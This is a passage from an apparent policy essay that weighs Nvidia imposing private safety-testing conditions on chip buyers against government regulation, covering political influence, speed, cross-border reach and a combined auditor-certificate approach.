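A private condition from Nvidia may not be independent of politics. Trump took credit for Huang's reinstatement in November 2026 and said the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do", Huamani and Madhani report. He also called on Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). If a president can influence who runs Nvidia, he can probably influence which lab gets a waiver. An informal request to grant one would leave less of a public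 record than a regulation.

Speed is the main argument for private conditions. Nvidia could put a clause in its next partner agreement within weeks, while the French investigation has lasted more than three years and Congress has debated location checks since 2025. Governments can also act quickly when they already have the authority. The export rule of November 2026 took effect three days after the Commerce Department announced it. But they would first have to create that authority for domestic safety testing, and labs release new models every few months.

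Contracts also apply across borders more easily than safety laws do. The same clause can bind a neocloud in Malaysia and another in Norway, even if neither country regulates AI training. Export controls also apply abroad, but other governments resent them as American policy, and China could see a private condition as American policy too. A Chinese lab that already can't buy Nvidia's best chips would have little to lose by refusing the condition.

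A government and Nvidia could combine the two approaches. The government could approve the test and the auditors, and Nvidia could make delivery depend on the certificate, much as electrical equipment makers rely on outside safety laboratories. Until then, Nvidia could use an independent standard and state in the contract that any law covering the same tests would replace it. Labs might accept that more readily than an open-ended right for Nvidia to judge them, and Nvidia would have a better answer if a European court asked why a chip seller was regulating AI.
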